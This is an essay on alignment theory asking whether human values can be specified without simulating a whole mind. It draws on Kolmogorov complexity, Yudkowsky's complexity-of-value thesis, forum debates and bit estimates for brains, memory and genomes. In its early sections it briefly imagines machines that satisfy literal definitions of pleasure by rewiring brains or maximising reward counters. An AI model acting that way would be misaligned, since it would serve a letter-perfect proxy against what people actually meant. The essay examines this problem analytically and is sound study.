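# Are human values too complex to specify without simulating the human mind?

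## What it means to specify values, and how their complexity is measured

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want. One of its older problems is whether anyone could write down what people want in enough detail for a machine to act on it. Many theorists doubt it because they think human values are too complex for any programmer to put into code. Some go further and claim that a person's values depend on so much of that person's mind, including memories and half-formed habits of judgement, that a full specification of those values would amount to a copy of the mind.

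Whether the stronger claim holds depends heavily on what "complex" and "simulate" mean. Computer science has an exact measure of complexity, and most of the writing on this question uses it, sometimes loosely. "Values" here means what a person wants for its own sake. Friendship is usually a value in this sense, but for most people money isn't, because they want it for what it buys.

### Utility functions and specifications

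The usual formal model of a person's values is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) describe an advanced AI's goals as such a function, one that scores states of the world. For people, a utility function is an idealisation. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that human preferences are often incoherent, and no single scoring fits incoherent preferences.

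A specification of values is a description of them exact enough for a machine to act on. To show how exact that is, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce any moral principles it receives, throughout the universe, but recognises only precise rules. Someone who asks it to maximise pleasure must first define pleasure. Current neuroscience describes pleasure as a kind of gloss that certain brain regions add to sensations. Given that definition, the genie could rebuild human brains so that lying motionless on the ground produces the maximum gloss. Given a broader definition, which counts any reward signal as pleasure, it could fill its surroundings with tiny programs that each run a reward counter as high as it will go. In both cases the genie would follow its instructions perfectly, but the definition would leave out part of what the person meant by "pleasure". Information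 theory offers a way to ask how much information is missing.

### Counting in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard illustrations. A string of ten thousand 1s and the first ten thousand digits of π both have low complexity, because short programs can print them. Ten thousand coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about ten thousand bits, since the shortest program is more or less "print" followed by the flips. The definition extends to functions, including utility functions. K of a function is the length of the shortest program that returns its value for any input, to any requested precision.

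K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A short Java program for x can be turned into a LISP program by putting a Java compiler, written in LISP, in front of it. The compiler's length is the same for every x, so the values of K(x) in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount. Because of this constant, single values of K mean little on their own, and comparisons start to be meaningful when the objects are much larger than the constant.

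There is also no general procedure for computing K. An ordinary compression program gives an upper bound, but lower bounds are harder to get. Grünwald and Vitányi go through the proof that any sound formal theory can prove only finitely many strings incompressible. Someone who thinks values are simple could therefore settle the debate by producing a short program that specifies them, while someone who thinks they are very complex cannot expect a proof and has to argue from plausibility or by counting.

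Suppose a person ranks twenty outcomes from best to worst, without ties and without any pattern. There are 20! possible rankings, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, so a code that gives each its own label needs $\log_2(20!)$ bits, or about 61. A few rankings, such as alphabetical order, can be described in fewer bits, but most cannot, because there are far fewer short programs than rankings. Fewer than $2^{51}$ programs are shorter than 51 bits, so fewer than one ranking in a thousand can be described in fewer than 51 bits, a saving of more than ten.

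If the person ranks the outcomes by weight and the machine has a scale, the specification is one line of code. The right measure here is conditional complexity, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Given the weights, the same line would rank a million outcomes, whereas an arbitrary ranking of them would take about 18.5 million bits to specify. Without the scale, the program has to contain the weights, or enough physics to calculate them, and may be as long as one for an arbitrary ranking. Conditional complexity doesn't count the information in y, which somebody else supplies, and much of the argument over human values is about what y should include.

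The 61-bit figure comes from counting alternatives and isn't an exact value of K, which at that size depends mostly on the choice of language. At 18.5 million bits, that choice matters little. A full utility function also takes more bits to specify than a ranking, because it records how much better one outcome is than another as well as which is better.

### Length and running time

K measures a program's length but not its running time. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts an example that Leonard Adleman gave in 1979. The number $2^{136}+1$ has a short description and is easy to compute from it. A random number of similar size has no short description. The phrase "the largest prime factor of $2^{136}+1$" is also a short description of a number, but finding that number's digits requires factoring a large number.

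Any object can also be produced by a long, fast program that just prints it. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) describes theorems about objects whose short programs all take unrealistically long to run. Charles Bennett calls this property logical depth. *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* (2019) gives the example of a book of mathematical theorems. The book's complexity is very low because everything in it follows from a few definitions, but regenerating it from those definitions would take a very long time. Some measures count both program length and running time. Leonid Levin's Kt, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses alongside other time-sensitive variants, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the time adds one bit.

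Values could be deep in Bennett's sense. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia-style article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the best-known statement of the complexity thesis, includes this possibility as a caveat. Perhaps a very small machine, with a hundred internal states, could pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one came out roughly like humanity. This would take an absurd amount of computing power. It would also create and destroy vast numbers of conscious beings, which Yudkowsky regards as a crime in itself. He therefore limits the thesis to methods of AI development that are workable and acceptable.

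### Simulating, predicting and pointing

One way for a machine to get the earlier person's ranking of the twenty outcomes is to simulate her, which means running a process that goes through the same steps as her mind and reading off the answer. This requires a detailed description of her mind and the time to run the simulation.

It could instead predict her, which only requires giving the same answers she would, by any method. A 61-bit table does this perfectly for these twenty outcomes without simulating a mind, but it doesn't cover a twenty-first. To handle outcomes nobody listed in advance, a predictor needs rules that generalise, and much of the dispute is about how closely those rules must follow the workings of the mind.

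The programmer could instead write a pointer, such as "the ranking that the woman at this address would give". A pointer identifies something without describing its contents. This one is very short because it leaves out her values themselves. It works only if the machine can find her and then ask her, watch her, or model her in one of the other two ways. In the notation above, K(ranking) is unchanged, but K(ranking|world) is small when the world includes her.

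Even if a machine had to simulate a mind to know its values, the programmers would not have to write the mind down, provided they could give the machine a pointer to the mind and the machine could measure and simulate it itself. The difficulty would then lie in the measurement and the running time. People who say that simulation is necessary sometimes mean that the programmers would have to write down the mind themselves.

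### Where complexity of value came from

The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, counting those its relatives carry. People hardly care about it. They use contraception, and nobody had the explicit concept before the twentieth century. Yudkowsky asks why selection did not produce creatures that want fitness and work out everything else. Such a creature seems possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving animals do not reproduce.

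Yudkowsky's answer is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. An animal that cannot foresee winter cannot eat fat in order to survive it, so the animals that spread were those that found fat rewarding. Separate rewards accumulated for food, sex, alliances, offspring and discovery. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." When the ancestors of humans began to reason about consequences, they used the new ability to pursue the rewards they already had, which was a far smaller change than rebuilding motivation around fitness.

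The evolutionary story explains fairly convincingly why people want many different things, but it doesn't measure how complex those wants are. "A thousand" is rhetoric, and even a thousand drives at a hundred bits each would fit in about 12 kilobytes. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, an older summary from the forum where Yudkowsky's ideas circulated, concludes from the same story that there is no reason to expect human values to reduce to one thing. This is a weaker claim than saying there is reason to expect that they don't. The wiki also concedes that the morally relevant values might be a manageable subset of the whole.

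The second piece of evidence in most discussions is a list of intrinsic goods by the moral philosopher William Frankena. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls it one of the most comprehensive such lists anyone has suggested, and adds that most philosophers who have written on the question have not held the hedonist view that only pleasure is good in itself. An earlier edition of the entry says the list still omits the intrinsic value of natural environments. Frankena was listing what is good, but the alignment literature uses his list as evidence of what people want, which overlaps with what is good but is not the same. A list that covers many people's values is also presumably longer than any one person's.

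Frankena's list is about 600 characters long, or just under 5,000 bits without compression, so in one sense human values already have a short description. It is useless to the Golem Genie because every term relies on the reader to supply most of its meaning. A person who reads "friendship" fills in the rest from a lifetime of having friends. The list is a short description of human values given a human reader, just as the ranking by weight has a short description given a scale.

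Yudkowsky tries to close that loophole in his Arbital article by supposing that programmers must finish an AI and then leave it alone, with no further advice or data from people. According to the complexity of value thesis, such an AI would need a utility function with high Kolmogorov complexity to do right. Yudkowsky contrasts this with factual reasoning, which may have a simple core of preferring simple hypotheses and updating on the evidence. A system that learns to answer some factual questions well can pick up that core and use it to answer very different ones. If values have no such core, a system's competence on one set of moral problems is much weaker evidence that it will handle the next set well.

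To illustrate why specifying values would take a lot of information, he imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a person living in a convincing illusion. The human then explains that relationships should be real, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that did not follow from the earlier ones. This is what one would expect if the full description were long, although the dialogue was written to make that point and only illustrates it.

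Yudkowsky also argues that human values cannot be compressed into a much shorter description. Most 1,000-byte strings can't be, and only about one in $10^{24}$ can be shortened to even 990 bytes. But that applies to strings drawn at random, which human values were not, and even data that looks random, such as the digits of π, can have a short description. He relies more on the record of attempts to reduce values to a simple principle, from Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure to Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that people value improvements in how well they compress their sensory information. Yudkowsky admits that he has no single proof that every such proposal must fail. He also argues that value is fragile, which concerns how much goes wrong when a specification is slightly incomplete.

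The Arbital definition of complexity of value denies only that there is a simple "non-meta" solution, a restriction people often omit when they repeat the thesis. In the comments, a reader guessed that a meta solution meant a low-level model of a human that the AI could run and keep querying. Yudkowsky replied that he meant anything that adds a level of indirection instead of hard-coding the goal. His examples include an AI that learns values from labelled data and asks about ambiguous cases, and coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more. So the thesis is compatible with a short program that refers to people and learns from them, and it was meant as an argument for building one.

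### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Write V for a person's utility function and M for a complete description of that person's mind. Discussions of complex values tend to slide between these claims:

1. V needs a long description. K(V) is too large for anyone to write V out by hand.
2. V needs about as long a description as the mind does, so that K(V) is close to K(M). This is the mind-size thesis.
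3. Nothing short of running the mind computes V.

Yudkowsky's article and the 2007 essay argue only that human values take a long description. The mind-size thesis is a much stronger claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mind takes a trillion bits to describe and its values take ten million. Writing the values by hand would be hopeless, yet their description would be only 1/100,000 as long as the mind's. If a short program of length c can compute V from M, then K(V) is at most K(M) + c, up to a constant, but it could be anywhere below that bound.

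The claim about running the mind concerns computation, and a long description can require little computation while a short one requires a lot. An arbitrary ranking of a million outcomes takes 18.5 million bits to store but almost no work to consult. The largest prime factor of $2^{136}+1$ can be described in one line, but finding it from that description takes much more work. V might be enormous and still readable from a table. It might also have a very short description, "what this woman would choose", that can't be used to rank outcomes until she, or something that works as her mind does, has chosen.

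## The argument that values are as complex as the mind

The mind-size thesis, that K(V) is close to K(M), usually appears as a remark in forum discussions of other topics, so anyone who wants to test it has to reconstruct most of the argument. People also tend to attribute it to essays that argued for a weaker claim.

### Early statements

Yudkowsky came close to this argument in 2007, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. An introductory web page, *Value is complex and fragile*, retells it. Someone wants a machine to save their mother's life and tries to spell out what that means. They have to say whether she is saved if her head is crushed but her body survives, or if only her head survives and a cryonics team is waiting outside to freeze it. Deciding whether a frozen head counts as a person requires judgements they never wrote down and perhaps never had to make before. The page concludes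 that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human value system".

The same page puts an upper limit on how much a full specification could need, because a brain is not infinitely complex. An AI with a complete map of someone's brain, down to the synapses and proteins, could in principle compute that person's judgements about any finite set of outcomes. This leaves open whether something smaller than the whole brain would be enough. In *Fake Utility Functions*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky makes only the weaker claim that people have many values, with "high Kolmogorov complexity". He later added a note to the essay on wishes, saying that its point concerns how complex a thing an AI would have to want and rejecting the reading that a superintelligent AI would find human values hard to predict.

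Phil Goetz went further in *Only humans can have human values* (2010), a LessWrong post, concluding that the only consistent way to build something that implements human values is "to produce more humans". The bluntest early version of the mind-size thesis is a comment under *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a philosophy paper summary that was on LessWrong by February 2011. Another commenter had asked why programmers couldn't prevent an AI's values from drifting by putting the right target into its utility function at the start. The commenter replied that nobody could ever know the target, and that the only utility function that could capture something as complex as human values "is our entire brain circuit". Earlier versions may well exist, but this comment already contains the full thesis, without an argument for it.

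### The premises

The argument begins with the premise that people generally judge a new outcome by drawing on perception, concepts, memory and emotion together. Suppose a woman has to decide whether to keep an old pear tree in her late father's garden or replace it with a pond. To compare the two plans, she has to picture both gardens, and she needs to know what trees and ponds are and what people do in gardens. She also remembers her father planting the tree, and the memory comes with a feeling. If any of this were different, she might choose differently.

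It also assumes that she works out her verdict when the question comes up, and that no separate part of her brain already stores a finished utility function with entries such as "pear tree, +7".

Defenders of the thesis infer that the only complete statement of a person's values is "whatever this mind would judge". Writing that statement out in full, without referring to the person, would require describing her whole mind, because any shorter description would omit something that could change her judgment in some case.

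Both premises are plausible, but the inference from them is weak. A mind is one program that computes V, but K(V) is the length of the shortest such program, and others can be far longer. For example, a neural network that has learned to add two-digit numbers may use thousands of weights, none of which stores the rule for addition, even though the function it computes fits on one line. The lack of a separate "addition module" is a fact about how the network is built, and it is weak evidence about how complex addition is. Likewise, the lack of a utility function in one spot in the brain is weak evidence about how complex human values are.

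### An upper bound and a lower bound

Let J be the rule for reading judgements off the mind. A simple J would be "give M a description of the outcome, run it, and record the score". A program that contains M and J computes V, so

$$K(V) \le K(M) + K(J) + c,$$

where c is the usual constant for the choice of language. The ceiling is close to K(M) only if J is short.

The simple J may not be good enough. The woman might score the pond higher after lunch, or when the description mentions dragonflies first, so J has to specify the conditions under which she answers and how long she may think. If her answers conflict, J also has to turn them into a single function. There is serious dispute over whether a short rule could distinguish her values from her mistakes. If J had to be very long, V could even be more complex than M.

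A lower bound comes from describing things in the opposite order. One way to describe a mind is to describe its values and then add whatever the values leave open:

$$K(M) \le K(V) + K(M|V) + c.$$

Rearranging gives K(V) ≥ K(M) − K(M|V) − c. The term K(M|V) is the information about the mind that someone who knows every judgement it would make still lacks. The mind-size thesis holds only if this term is small compared with K(M). That means someone who knew all of the woman's judgements, and nothing else about her, would have to be able to reconstruct almost her entire mind. If J is short, K(V) is smaller than K(M) by K(M|V), apart from small terms.

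### A mind that knows telephone numbers

A toy mind might have two parts: an incompressible 10,000-bit program that scores outcomes, and a list of 1,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers that the mind can recite but never uses in scoring. Each number takes $\log_2(10^{10})$, or about 33.2 bits, so the list takes about 33,200 bits and the whole mind about 43,200. The program, which represents the mind's values, takes up less than a quarter of the total. Nobody could recover any of the telephone numbers from the scores alone. If the mind memorises a million numbers instead, it grows to about 33 million bits, but its values don't change.

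Memories and values are harder to separate in real minds, and a defender of the thesis can say that any memory might matter to some judgement. The woman might be fond of her childhood telephone number and want to keep it. In that case the number belongs in V and adds about 33 bits. But this adds only the numbers she is fond of. For K(V) to approach K(M), nearly everything she remembers would have to matter in this way, including the lyrics of songs she dislikes and the layout of every supermarket she has shopped in.

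The defender can make a better reply using bets. Suppose a person is offered a choice between £10 if her sister's telephone number is above 5,000,000,000 and £10 if it isn't. Her choice reveals one bit of the number, and 34 well-chosen offers reveal all of it. Similar bets would reveal almost anything she knows and can act on. If V has to cover every choice she would make, then V contains most of her knowledge, and the mind-size thesis is much closer to the truth.

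But V doesn't have to cover all of that, because a utility function scores outcomes in which the facts are already settled. She either has the £10 or doesn't, and she wants it whatever her sister's number is. The number affects her choice through her beliefs. So the thesis is far more plausible if "values" means everything a person would choose than if it means what they want for its own sake, and much depends on whether anyone can separate a person's wants from their beliefs.

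### Goetz's network of values

According to one contested theory, moths circle lamps because they steer by keeping a constant angle to the moon. Goetz asks whether such a moth believes that the lamp is the moon, has a preference about the moon, or just runs an instinctive motor program. He argues that brains contain no principled distinction that would settle the question.

Goetz's best human example is an anecdote about a psychology professor who paced while he lectured. His students leaned forward whenever he moved to the left of the room and looked bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving his whole lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. An observer could say that he was biased towards the left, or that he preferred attentive students and acted on that preference without knowing it. Goetz says there is no right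 answer. He concludes that a value consists of knowledge, algorithms and environment together, and that changing any of these makes it a different value.

He also argues that values depend on one another in circles, with none of them foundational. He compares this to geometry, where mathematicians can choose different statements as axioms and still arrive at the same system. A person's preferences can settle into several stable arrangements, and each looks obviously right to someone already in it. He therefore thinks that someone who copies a person's stated preferences into a new agent that has better logic and different surroundings can't claim that the agent has the same values.

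Goetz compares contraception with the fear of snakes to show that intuition can't support the distinction. People evolved to like sex because it led to children, yet most don't think that couples who use contraception are making a mistake. They count the liking itself as the value and ignore its evolutionary purpose. If they treated the fear of snakes the same way, they would have to defend it as a human value even in a world full of friendly robotic snakes. Few people would, and Goetz can find no consistent rule behind the two judgments.

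Some readers of the post did not see a problem. One counted the taste for fat and sugar as a real value, which a person's wish for health can outweigh. Another pointed out that an AI that serves people has to want them to have the experiences they want, but doesn't have to like sugar itself. Goetz replied that he had been discussing AIs that have human values themselves. That limits his conclusion considerably, since an AI could have an accurate description of the woman's preferences without sharing her memories or her appetite.

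Goetz's argument is also hard to reconcile with the mind-size thesis. If a value includes the environment, a full specification has to describe more than the mind, and K(V) would be larger than K(M). If human values are undefined in unfamiliar surroundings, as he also claims, there is no complete V to measure. He does accept that claims about a person's values can be true or false within that person's own decision process and environment. V exists within those limits, but its shortest description may still be much shorter than the mind's, just as the rule for addition is much shorter than the adding network.

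His argument about beliefs is stronger. If there is no principled line between beliefs and preferences, there is no principled reason to leave out the sister's telephone number. But cases like the professor's corner only show that the line is blurred in places. Hardly anyone would say that the woman wants the sister's number for its own sake.

*EA's brain-over-body bias and the embodied value problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also extends values beyond the mind, to the body. The human body has thousands of adaptations that the brain doesn't model and can't articulate, and the post counts these as values. On that view, a complete description of the mind would miss some of a person's values. But this is a very broad use of the word "values". Most people want to be healthy but have no opinion about the right concentration of sodium in their blood. Their wish for health refers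 to the body's physiology without containing the details.

### How much of the brain's complexity is relevant

Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai, two regular contributors to LessWrong, argued about this more directly. Nesov argues that only a few of the huge number of possible value systems are simple, and that people would have one of those few only if they had been built cleanly, with an explicit goal controlling everything else. But human brains, he says, have "a lot of accidental complexity in every joint", and he sees no reason to expect a simple goal to come out of them. He compares this to expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and arrange itself in a regular grid.

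Dai asks why all that complexity should be relevant to values. A person with Tourette syndrome may curse at random, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others. A complete description of their brains would have to include these tendencies, but it doesn't follow that the person with Tourette syndrome wants to curse, or that a specification of their values should mention it. Dai thinks the argument still has to show that a substantial fraction of the complexity is relevant, including for people who would discard much of it on reflection. Boredom came up in the same discussion as a possible example, since someone can have it as an emotion and a habit without seeing any reason to make it one of their preferences.

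Nesov answered that the burden of proof lies with whoever thinks values are simple. Brains hold a great deal of data, and at least some of it matters. Simplicity is rare, he argued, so we would need strong evidence to believe that the part that matters is simple. He saw no more reason to start from the idea that values are simple than from the idea that the future should contain a perfect replica of himself from 1995. Another participant doubted that simplicity is rare, since much of mathematics is simple. But unlike human motives, the subjects mathematicians study are chosen partly for their simplicity.

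If the right answer is complex, programmers can rule out any plan that requires them to code it by hand. Dai thought that if it might be simple, someone could conceivably find it within a few decades and put it directly into an AI.

Nesov's argument is fairly strong against very simple values, but it doesn't support the mind-size thesis and may count against it. Judgements that preserved nearly every detail of the mind that made them would also be rare, because most ways of summarising a large, messy object lose most of the detail. In his own comparison, recording the positions of the air molecules in a room takes an astronomical number of bits, but the pressure on the walls depends on only a few averages. A person's values might depend on the brain in the way that pressure depends on the molecules, or they might depend on many particular details. The pear tree example shows that some private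 memories matter, and Dai's examples show that some details don't, though he doesn't say how many.

### Whether people can value more than they can comprehend

A different argument tries to set an upper bound below K(M) on the complexity of values. People can only have preferences about things they can consider, so what they can care about is limited by what they can comprehend, at least until they start modifying their own minds. Explicit human reasoning handles only a few ideas at a time, and if people could only value what they can reason about explicitly, their values would be much simpler than their brains.

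The main objection is that people evaluate many things without understanding how they do it. Someone who hears a song and finds it beautiful has used a lot of neural machinery that they can't inspect, and any reasons they give may be invented afterward. If V has to reproduce these judgments for every possible song, it has to include that machinery or something that gives the same results.

One reply is to count the machinery as part of the person's ability to comprehend. On this reading, a caveman comprehends his spear because he can grasp how it behaves in normal use, even though he knows nothing about atoms. But if "comprehension" covers everything the brain does when it evaluates something, the limit rises back towards K(M) and the argument no longer adds anything to the upper bound.

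A more modest reply is that people remember their experiences inexactly, have only limited control over them, and can't access anyone else's at all. Perhaps they want "music that moves me" for its own sake and leave the details to the machinery of the mind. Similarly, someone can want real diamonds without knowing what diamonds are made of. In both cases the preference is short but points to something complicated. So the ceiling is plausible for the preferences people state and deliberate about. Whether it holds for all of V depends on whether a specification may use such pointers. Without them, the specification has to describe what moves the person, and that description could be long.

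### Evidence from the brain

Neuroscience could in principle test the premise that no separate part of the brain stores a person's values. *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, a LessWrong post, predicts that this premise will prove false. It argues that although people don't maximise expected utility, they belong to some class of decision-making systems. In any such system, according to the post, one component must specify the goals while the rest works out how to achieve them. The post proposes finding that component in people and idealising it. If the component exists and is compact, K(V) could be far below K(M).

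Brain-imaging research gives this view some support. Activity in two regions in particular, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead and the striatum deep in the brain, tends to rise with how much a person values what is on offer, across goods as different as food and money. This looks like a common scale for comparing unlike things. But the signal is not a store of the person's values, just as the dial on a kitchen scale shows the weight of anything placed on it but contains no list of weights. When the woman thinks about the pear tree, any value signal in her prefrontal cortex depends on what other regions supply about the tree and her father, so copying the region that carries the signal would not copy her values.

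One answer in a 2022 LessWrong discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, spreads values more widely, over many competing brain circuits, and refers to work by Kaj Sotala. Sotala has suggested that the brain may encode its value function through affect, the good or bad feeling that attaches to things. Affect can attach to almost any concept a person has, so a list of someone's affective responses might be long, but it would still leave out much of what the person knows.

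Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, gives the most detailed mechanism, building on work by Steven Byrnes and others. He warns that much of it is speculative and many details are probably wrong. In his account, the sensory and language areas of the cortex learn a model of the world by predicting their inputs. The basal ganglia use rewards such as food, signalled by dopamine, to learn which actions to repeat. The prefrontal cortex draws on both to make plans. Most people in rich countries meet their basic needs easily, so innate rewards leave many of their decisions open. Concepts such as "fair" or "loyal", which people mostly learn from their culture, then guide much of what they do. A learned reward system attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts, and habits of thought in the prefrontal cortex turn them into behaviour.

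If this is roughly right, the brain has no finished utility function. A person's values are spread across concepts, the feelings attached to them, and habits, and these can conflict. Someone may drop an ideology but keep judging people by its standards for years. Feelings also spread between associated concepts. When a person who likes one political position keeps hearing it mentioned with another, the second starts to feel right too, even if the two have no logical connection. A specification that had to predict such shifts would need a lot of detail about how the person's concepts are arranged.

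This is probably the best evidence that ordinary, apparently irrelevant experience shapes values. It is weaker evidence for the mind-size thesis, because the effect of an experience can be much smaller than the experience. A thousand conversations that paired two political positions might leave only a slightly warmer feeling about one of them. A specification of the resulting value would need to include the feeling and the concept but not the conversations, even if the person remembers them all.

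Millidge himself thinks that human values may be impossible to specify perfectly but are highly compressible. Many of the concepts in his account are also widely shared. The woman with the garden has most of hers in common with everyone who speaks her language, so K(V) could be very large and K(V|shared concepts) much smaller. The remaining information would include how she feels about those concepts and some private facts, such as who planted the pear tree.

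## Estimates of how much information human values contain

Nobody has measured the complexity of a person's values, K(V). Researchers have instead estimated how much information is in things that hold those values or help produce them, including the brain's connections, a lifetime of learning and the genome. The estimates range from a couple of hundred bytes to hundreds of terabytes, mostly because they bound different quantities.

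### What a brain could store

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, and on the standard view the brain stores memories by changing the strengths of its synapses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how finely a brain can set those strengths. They reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, from electron microscope images. In a few places a single neuron had formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair had the same history of activity, so any difference in their sizes showed how imprecisely the brain sets them. The typical variation within a pair was only about 8%. Across the whole sample, sizes varied by a factor of 60, which leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, and $\log_2 26$ is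 about 4.7 bits. With about $10^{14}$ synapses in a human brain, the total is

$$10^{14} \times 4.7 = 4.7 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bits} \approx 59\ \text{terabytes}.$$

This figure is a rough extrapolation from about twenty pairs of rat synapses to the whole human brain, and Bartol and colleagues regard 4.7 bits as a lower bound on what one synapse can store. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory* gives estimates of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ for the number of synapses, so at 4.7 bits per synapse the total could be from 6 to 590 terabytes.

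Synaptic strengths also leave out which neurons are connected. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* argues that the location of a synapse can store information as well as its strength. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) uses 33 bits per synapse to identify one of $10^{10}$ neurons. For $10^{14}$ synapses that comes to about 410 terabytes, which the paper rounds up to a petabyte. Using the unrounded figure, storing both the strengths and the connections would take about 470 terabytes.

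The brain's storage capacity, like a disk's, limits how much it can hold but doesn't measure how much it actually holds. The brain is also highly redundant, and a complete list of its connections would include many chance details of growth that don't affect anything the person thinks or wants.

### What a person learns

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember*, estimated the size of human memory from memory tests rather than synapses. People who read with concentration retained about 1.2 bits a second, which comes to about 1.8 billion bits over 70 years at sixteen waking hours a day. Picture recognition gave an estimate of 3.4 billion bits, and vocabulary gave half a billion. Landauer's estimates clustered around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is less than 1/400,000 of the synapse-based estimate of 59 terabytes. He speculated that the spare capacity lets people retrieve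 facts so flexibly.

*How Complex Are Individual Differences*, an essay by the writer Gwern, collects similar figures. One estimate, based on data from flashcard users, is that a person who reviewed for ten minutes a day for 80 years would memorize at most 240,000 facts. At less than a kilobyte each, these facts would take up less than 240 megabytes.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much information an English speaker learns about the language. Its best guess is 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 to 40.8 million. Nearly all of this is word meanings, at 300 bits for each of 40,000 words, while grammar takes fewer than 700 bits in total.

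At 300 bits a word, the forty or so terms in Frankena's list of intrinsic goods would take about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. But those 300 bits only locate a word in a space of possible meanings that the learner already has, so they would help the Golem Genie no more than the list itself would.

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how much information a person's feelings about their concepts might add. Recording one of 32 degrees of liking or dislike for each of 40,000 concepts would take 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. But people also react to combinations. For example, someone can like dogs and white carpets without wanting both in one house. There are about 800 million pairs of concepts, so one bit for each pair would take 100 megabytes, nearly as much as Landauer's estimate of everything an adult remembers. People can't have learned a separate reaction to every pair, so most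 of these reactions must follow from something more compact.

A higher estimate of lifetime learning comes from the speed of human behaviour, which Zheng and Meister (2024) put at about 10 bits a second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. An expert typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit, because context makes most letters easy to guess. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded takes about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, or about 12 bits a second. Other activities in their survey range from about 5 to 50 bits a second. Cook (2026) calculates in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that a person who took in 10 bits a second for a century, without sleeping, would accumulate $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. At 50 bits a second, the total would be 20 gigabytes.

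As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains, this rate counts only the distinctions that affect the outcome of a task. For a typist, it includes which keys she presses but not how hard she presses them. It also excludes her being moved to tears by the manuscript, although that may change what she cares about. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports another objection, from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, that the limit leaves out the unconscious control of movement, where they think most of a person's information flows. Their objection affects estimates of the information in a mind more than estimates of the information in its values, since hardly any preferences depend on the exact muscle commands for riding a bicycle.

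### What the genome supplies

The human genome has about 3.3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters and so takes 2 bits, which gives a total of 6.6 billion bits, or about 825 megabytes. Much of it probably does nothing. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for stretches where natural selection has removed insertions and deletions, a sign that the sequence has a function. Their 8.2% comes to a little under 70 megabytes. An earlier comparison of the human genome with those of 33 other mammals, *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome*, found about 215 million constrained bases, or 54 megabytes. Both estimates include DNA for the rest of the body, such as the liver and bones, as well as the brain.

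One person's genome takes even less data to store if it is recorded only as differences from a reference genome. Gwern's essay puts those differences at about 125 megabytes under one encoding, and perhaps only a few megabytes under better ones.

The genome and a century at 10 bits a second come to less than 5 gigabytes. Discover's *The information entering our brains dwarfs the amount coming out* quotes Zheng and Meister's remark that all this would fit on a "key-chain thumb drive". If genes and experience were the only sources of what matters in a mind, 5 gigabytes would also be a rough upper bound on K(V), provided that the rule for reading judgements off a mind is short. But a machine would have to grow the mind from this data before anyone could look up a preference.

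### Growing people from a short description

The LessWrong post *Just How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses this kind of growing to put an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of human values. It starts with the human genome and the genomes of enough crops to support farming, then adds basic biochemistry, such as the table that matches DNA codes to amino acids, and data on the Earth's climate and chemical elements. Together these come to about ten gigabytes. A powerful enough computer could use this data to simulate people and study them until it knew what humans value to any precision, so the data and the instructions for the study together are a description of human values. The post suggests that this bound may be ten or a hundred times too high, because much of the genome is irrelevant and some of the rest is predictable from the fact that it belongs to a viable intelligent species.

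The post concedes that its bound leaves out history and social context. A simulation that started from the genome would produce people, but not the woman with the pear tree, whose father and garden depended on a particular past. To specify her values, the programmers would have to add a record of that past, or at least of its effects on her. So the bound applies to whatever humans value because they are human, and we can infer little from it about K(V) for any one person.

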